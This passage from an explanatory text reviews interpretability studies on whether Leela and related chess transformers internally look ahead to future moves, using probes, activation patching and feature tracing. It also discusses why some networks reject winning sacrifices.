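A network could in principle carry out a small search within its layers. Evidence for one would have to show three things:

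1. The network represents moves or positions that could arise later in the game.
2. It evaluates them, so that a line ending in checkmate counts for more than one that loses a piece.
3. Its choice depends on these evaluations, so that changing an evaluation can change the move.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for what they call look-ahead, the network's use of information about future moves. This is weaker than a full search because a single line of play is enough, whereas a full search also compares several lines, including different replies by the opponent.

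The study used a Leela transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It is probably the T82 network from the DeepMind tournament, since it has the same name and score of 88.6% on the tournament's puzzles. If so, T82 is a transformer, not a convolutional network. For each of the 64 squares, the network computes a list of 768 numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. Researchers can therefore examine what information the network holds about a particular square after a particular layer.

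### Probing and activation patching

A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the player's move after next, the activations must contain information about that move, but the network may never use it. The probe might also be computing much of the answer itself, so researchers train a second probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

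Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. It works like this:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position that spoils this move, and run the network on the altered position.
3. Run the network on the original position again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
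4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

A large fall means the replaced activations carried information the network needed. Researchers usually measure the fall in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. If *p* starts at 50%, a fall of 1 in the log odds reduces it to 27%, and a fall of 2 reduces it to 12%.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers alter the position. Removing the queen would reveal little because it would change activations all over the board. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving one piece. They kept those that lowered the network's probability for the correct move to below 10% but hardly affected a much weaker network. These changes matter for reasons that simple rules of thumb tend to miss.

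### A future move in a Leela network

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead in positions where it should be especially useful, and did not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those where the main network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, but a weaker network with only 390,000 parameters gave each of them at most 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, with a probability of at least 50% from the weaker network. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

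The main network had to solve the puzzles because the methods look for one particular line. Jenner and colleagues explain in the conference version of the paper that if a network fails a puzzle, it could be following any of many wrong lines, so it is unclear which one to look for.

In one of the paper's examples, White moves a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third ply, but the paper calls every ply a move, so its "3rd move" is White's second. If the network looks ahead to choose the knight move, its activations for h4 should affect that choice even though no piece goes there on the first ply.

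Across all the puzzles, patching layer 10 at the square where the third ply ends lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%.

The important square also changes from layer to layer. It is the square where the altered position differs from the original in the early layers, the destination of the third ply in the middle layers, and the destination of the first ply in the last layers. Information about the future move therefore seems to travel to the square where it is needed to choose the immediate move.

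Part of this transfer takes place in head 12 of layer 12, an attention head, which is a component that passes information between squares. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. When the researchers zeroed only the weight that carries information from the third ply's destination square to the first ply's, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

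Other heads may help the network work out what the future move would achieve. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They then blocked information from leaving the third ply's destination square through the heads that matched the piece moving there. In the rook example, this would hide the squares that a rook on h4 attacks. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

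A probe predicted the destination of the third ply with 92% accuracy from the activations after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The accuracy was this high partly because of the choice of puzzles, since no probe could predict the third ply so well if the opponent had several good replies.

Jenner and colleagues report similar results for the network's value output.

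Together, these experiments are good evidence that the network represents a future move and that its choice of move depends on that representation. The evidence that it evaluates the future position is weaker, because blocking the piece-movement heads suggests that the consequences of the third ply matter but does not show how the network scores them.

The results also depend on the type of tactic. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the full puzzle set, the figure is 47%. Most of the effects are weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles, where setting that single weight in head 12 to zero had less effect than removing the other 4,095. The network may have a mechanism specific to sacrifices, and the experiments provide little evidence about quiet positions,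 which may have no single correct line.

### Longer lines and a second candidate move

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs of later moves in the same network. He reused most of the same puzzles for lines of three and five plies and added about 2,200 puzzles with seven-ply lines. He grouped the puzzles by which moves in the line share a destination square, because the network seemed to process these groups differently.

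The fifth ply had a measurable effect in most of these groups. The effect was strongest when the opponent's first two replies each captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else. It almost disappeared when the fifth ply landed on the square the opponent had just moved to.

The seventh ply is the player's fourth move, and Cruz describes it as close to the network's limit. Probes could still predict its destination better than from a random network, but with low accuracy. When he claims that the network handles information "up to seven moves ahead", he is counting plies, and the evidence for the seventh is much weaker than for the third.

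The same attention head that carries information back from the third ply also carries it back from the fifth. Cruz found that it responds to the arrangement of the moves more than to how far away they are. For example, it is active when the opponent captures a piece and the player then moves elsewhere, whether this happens at the start of the line or two plies later. Reusing one mechanism at different points in a line is more like running an algorithm than storing a separate pattern for each length of line. He also found that head 17 in the same layer mattered more in lines without a checkmate.

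Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line of play. He selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the destination square of the third ply in B's line often made the network more likely to choose A, and patching the corresponding square in A's line often made it more likely to choose B. The network's choice between the two moves therefore depends partly on how each line continues.

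The network could produce that result without comparing the two lines internally. The probabilities of all the legal moves add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability, even if the network scores them separately. In lines where the opponent first captures the moved piece, Cruz found that head 12 carried information back along each line independently. This looks more like two short calculations side by side than a search in which the result of one calculation changes the next.

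The evidence about the opponent's moves is also incomplete, although a minimax search spends most of its computation on them. Probes found some information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares where those replies land had no clear separate effect unless the player's moves used the same squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter much. Testing whether the network compares several replies would require positions in which the best reply is hard to find and changes the right first move.

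Cruz acknowledges that his methods cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Winning moves that the last layer rejects

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied cases in which the network seems to ignore the result of an internal search. They used the same Leela network and the logit lens, a technique that shows which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing.

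They first entered the policy from each layer in a tournament as a separate player. The table gives the ratings of some of them.

| Policy taken from | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14, the normal output | 2268 |

Play improves slowly through the middle layers and then very quickly, with the last layer alone adding 598 points. In some puzzles, however, the winning move is the top choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

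In this set, 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice and 77% begin with a check, while the network's own choice is a quiet move 68% of the time. In 97% of the puzzles, the value output rates the position after the winning move higher than the position after the chosen move. A one-ply lookup with the same network would therefore rarely choose the same wrong move.

A middle layer may sometimes favour the correct move by accident, especially if it favours captures and checks in general. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third ply's destination square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Probes predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, setting a single attention weight in head 12 to zero cut the probability of the correct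 move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The information about the future move was still present and still raised the correct move's probability, but not enough to make it the network's first choice.

The researchers then tried to find out what outweighs it. They took hand-written scoring terms from an older version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats, and measured which ones each layer's preferred moves tended to improve. Early and middle layers favoured moves that attack the opponent's king, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

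The researchers changed this preference by adjusting the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 92.4% of the 10,000 tournament puzzles instead of 88.6%. The same change recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the strength of the adjustment. Adjustments in random directions helped much less.

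This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it may not fully explain them. In the tournament puzzles, the adjustment recovered 62% of the forgotten ones and also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved. Based on the published figures, puzzles that no layer had solved make up roughly 45% of the newly solved ones. So the adjustment seems to make the network more aggressive in general, as well as restoring moves it had rejected. That helps in puzzles, which reward aggression, but it could make the network play worse in ordinary games.

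The researchers also ran the kind of MCTS that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles. The winning move received an average of 93% of the visits and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The search could follow the sacrifice and back up the result, which overcame the network's initial preference for a safe move. Inside the network, information about a winning line is one influence among many, and a general preference can outweigh it.

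Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested their cause only in this one. Miłosz and colleagues point out that this network is smaller than BT4. They suspect that something similar happens in BT4, because when it fails a puzzle, the winning move is so often its second choice. But this ranking alone does not show what happened in earlier layers.

### Tracing candidate moves through BT4

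The experiments so far start with a known line of moves and look for signs of it inside the network. Lin and colleagues instead tried to find out what BT4 computes without deciding in advance what to look for.

A single activation usually mixes many kinds of information, so Lin and colleagues trained simpler replacements for BT4's attention and feed-forward modules. These approximate each module's output using only a few active components, called features, at a time. Features are easier to interpret. For instance, one becomes active on squares that an enemy rook covers along a row, and another on squares where the player's queen could give checkmate. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for BT4's individual neurons.

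The researchers traced a candidate move by removing features one at a time and recording how much the move's probability changed. They then kept the most influential features and measured how these affected one another, which produced a map of the computation behind that move.

The main example is a position in which BT4 prefers a pawn capture to an immediate checkmate. White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can take a pawn on h7. The table shows how several changes affected the probability of the mating move.

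| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block three features from carrying information about the bishop to h7 | 23.4% |
| Make h7 register as covered by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove White's own pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Leave the pawn there but remove the feature that detects it | 90.6% |

The first two changes make sense because the checkmate needs the bishop's support and would fail if the rook could take the queen. BT4 seems to combine the right facts about attack and defence, and its choice depends on them.

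The last two changes reveal a mistake that a one-ply search would not make. The pawn on g2 does not affect whether the queen gives checkmate, yet its presence lowers the probability of that move from about 92% to 29%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to BT4 giving too much weight to defending its own king.

The researchers also compared the maps for BT4's two favourite moves in a large set of positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and measured the overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 7%, or about 13 shared features. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, it was under 2%, or about three features. Features also had much stronger effects on other features for the same move than on those for the rival move.

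Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning. BT4 seems to score its candidate moves largely separately and compare the scores at the end, which resembles how policy play looks from outside. In MCTS, by contrast, the result of one simulation guides the next. The measurements cannot rule out some similar influence between candidate moves in BT4, because they are averages and the maps leave out weaker connections.

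This part of the study covers a wider range of positions than the selected puzzles, but it measures how separate the candidate moves are, not how far ahead BT4 looks. The researchers give individual examples of look-ahead, including one that reproduces the kind Jenner and colleagues found. Some features remain hard to interpret, and the replacement modules only approximate the originals.

### Search or patterns that include future moves

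A network could produce many of these results without working through a line. Strong chess players know standard checkmates that take several moves. Someone who recognizes the knight sacrifice on g6 also knows that the rook must be able to reach h4. A network that had learned this pattern would need information about h4, and a probe could use that information to predict the rook move. Patching h4 would remove the pattern and lower the probability of the sacrifice.

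On this reading, the network has stored a very large number of patterns that extend over several moves. Each pattern would still have to include future moves, so the experiments of Jenner and colleagues would give much the same results. The difference should appear in unfamiliar positions, which a general procedure for working out moves can handle but a stored pattern can't unless they are similar enough to positions in the training data.

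An online critic of the 2024 paper tested this with 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. Such problems often contain positions unlike those in real games. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. But when the problem was a forced mate, its value output put White's winning chances at only about 40% on average if it had chosen correctly and 30% if it had not. If the network had found the mate, its estimate should have been close to 100%.

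One of the paper's researchers replied that these problems were probably so hard that the network often got the first move right without finding the line that justified it. The researchers had tried to exclude such cases by removing puzzles that a weak network could solve. The composed problems therefore suggest that a correct first move is poor evidence of look-ahead, but they do not contradict the patching results on the selected puzzles. The researcher who replied also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

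The two readings may be closer than they sound, because many mixtures are possible between a table of memorized positions and a program that tries every move. Cruz's attention head seems to apply the same operation to different pieces, squares and stages of a line, which makes it more general than a memorized position. But it works only for certain arrangements of moves, so it is much less general than alpha-beta. The 15 layers could combine a few such operations with many learned patterns.

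Repeating the patching on boards with extra queens or in Chess960 would be more informative, because stored patterns should fit those positions less often. If the same heads still carried information about future moves and the network still chose good moves, a general procedure would be more likely. Researchers could also compare positions that differ only in the length of the winning line. This would help show whether the network looks further ahead when it needs to or each tactical pattern has its own fixed length.

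### What a search log provides

Researchers can observe the search in an alpha-beta or MCTS engine directly, without having to infer it. The program can record every position it generates, the score it gives each one and when its preferred move changes. An MCTS log also includes the number of visits to each move.

The log also makes it easy to test whether the scores cause the choice. In the small tree from the beginning, minimax plays A because A is worth 3 and B is worth −5. Changing the score of A1 from 3 to −6 would make A worth −6, and the program would play B. Activation patching is the same kind of intervention, but the meaning of each number in a network isn't known in advance. Researchers first have to find which activations represent a future move, and they may miss information spread over many squares or layers.

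A log records the score that Stockfish or Leela gave a position, but not why the engine's network produced that score. When an engine misjudges a fortress, the log can show similar mistaken scores throughout the tree, but finding their cause would still require examining the network.

### DeepMind's transformer

All these experiments used Leela networks, and none tested the DeepMind transformer. Jenner and colleagues say only that it may also have learned to look ahead, because its architecture and strength are similar to Leela's. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that its final layers may override good moves.

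The results from Leela may not carry over to the DeepMind networks, which learned from different kinds of label. The strongest DeepMind player also scores each legal move in a separate run of the network, so it cannot compare its candidate moves inside the network. Any internal search would have to start after the candidate move, with the opponent's replies.

This design could make it easier to study the bishop capture on h3 that lost a piece in the published game. A researcher could give the network that move and probe for White's refutation, the pawn move to g4. If the probe found the refutation but patching it did not change the score, the network would contain the refutation without using it. If the probe found no trace of the pawn move, the blunder would be a failure to look ahead at all.
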